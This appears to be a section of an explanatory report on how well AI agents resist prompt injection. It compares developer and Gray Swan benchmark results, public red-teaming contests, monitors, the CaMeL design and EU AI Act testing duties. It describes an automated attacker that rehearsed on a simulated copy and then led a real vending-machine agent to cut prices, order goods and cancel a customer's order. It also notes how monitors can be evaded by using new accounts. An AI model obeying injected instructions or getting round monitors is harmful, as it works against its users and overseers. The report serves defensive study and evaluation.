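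| Version | OpenAI's indirect tests, average per attempt | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two tests rank the versions in opposite orders. Luna did best in OpenAI's tests and worst on the benchmark, so resistance to OpenAI's test attacks appears to be a poor guide to resistance to other attacks. On the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol did almost no better than GPT-5.5, which attacks broke 20.8% of the time. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time, a tenth as often as attacks on Sol.

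Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, and the two companies may have run the models with different settings. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.5 on attacks from early versions of GPT-Red, so its score does not show how GPT-5.6 would have done without adversarial training. The benchmark is still a reason to doubt that OpenAI's large gains carry over to attacks from other sources. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 by replaying human attacks from the 2025 contest and found no genuine successes, which suggests that results from replayed attacks depend heavily on which attacks the testers choose.

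Public contests let people invent new attacks as they go. In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built from 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes the later contest whose scenarios OpenAI reused, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. In each contest, every model failed at least once, though these results do not show how often models fail in ordinary use.

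When contestants fail to break a model today, the model may be more robust, or fewer capable people may have attacked it. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that in 2024 skilled contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive says that fewer people are able and willing to do it. In October 2026, Gray Swan began a new contest, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with $300,000 in prizes for indirect injections.

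In December 2026, the company launched a public tracker of AI risks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers given 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. The choice of model therefore matters, even if none is immune.

Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls what they report, but it is not wholly independent of the companies it tests. According to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, Gray Swan's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of its founders sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

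Developers' own reports are hard to compare because they disclose different things. VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published success rates for 1 to 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6, while OpenAI gave only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 and Google gave only relative improvements for Gemini 3. A benchmark also can't distinguish models that all reach the maximum score. On OpenAI's test of known injections through connected apps, GPT-5.5 Instant and the updated GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 1.000.

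### Protection around the model

Because training does not stop every attack, developers add monitors that watch for attacks in use. A monitor can help even if it misses most of them. Suppose each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success, and a monitor detects 1% of failed attempts and permanently locks the attacker out the first time it detects one. The attacker then has at most about a 5% chance of succeeding before being locked out, however many attempts they plan.

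That protection weakens if the attacker can open new accounts or practise elsewhere. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulated copy, then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. A monitor on the real machine would have recorded few or none of the failed attempts.

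Anthropic's browser tests show how much such layers can add. The Space Lab reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.70% of the time without added safeguards. Anthropic then added probes that look for injections in what the model reads, and a separate classifier that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. With both, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. The failure rate on similar scenarios could still be about 2%, and attackers who study the safeguards may find ways around them.

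Repairing a model quickly limits how long a newly discovered attack remains useful. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI takes attacks people have found and has GPT-Red generate variations of them. Training on many variations should protect a model better than training on the original attack alone, but the repair can't begin until somebody has found and reported the attack.

A system's design can limit the damage even when a prompt injection succeeds. For example, a malicious email can't make an agent empty a bank account that the agent can't access. TechRepublic recommends giving agents only the access a task needs, having ordinary software check each action against the user's permissions, and requiring a person to approve payments, data exports and deletions.

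Debenedetti and others took this approach further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, uses two language models. The first receives the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program listing the steps. The second reads outside content and extracts facts from it, but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that breaks a stated policy.

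Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in some meeting notes and email him a report. An attacker who has edited the notes cannot add a step that deletes files, because the program was complete before either model read the notes. The attacker could still replace Bob's address with another. A policy can stop this by requiring the user's approval before the agent sends a private report to an address taken from an untrusted document.

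Software enforces the rules, so the protection does not depend on the model recognising the attack. Like a certificate, the protection extends only to what the rules cover. It cannot stop a false statement in the notes from reaching a summary, and a badly written rule may allow a harmful action. The design also works poorly for requests such as "do what this email asks", where the steps depend on the outside content.

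### Adversarial testing in European law

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must assess and reduce those risks, including by evaluating the models with state-of-the-art methods and by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. They must also report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to be resilient to attack, including through measures against adversarial examples where appropriate.

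Article 55 sets no maximum attack success rate and does not require proof that a model has no failures. A developer can comply with the testing duty even if the tests find successful attacks, which is part of their purpose. Compliance therefore shows that the developer searched for failures and kept a record, but how much evidence of robustness it provides depends on how the search was done. To interpret an attack success rate of 0.05%, a regulator would need to know who made the attacks, how many attempts each attacker had, whether the attackers could adapt, and which safeguards were switched on.
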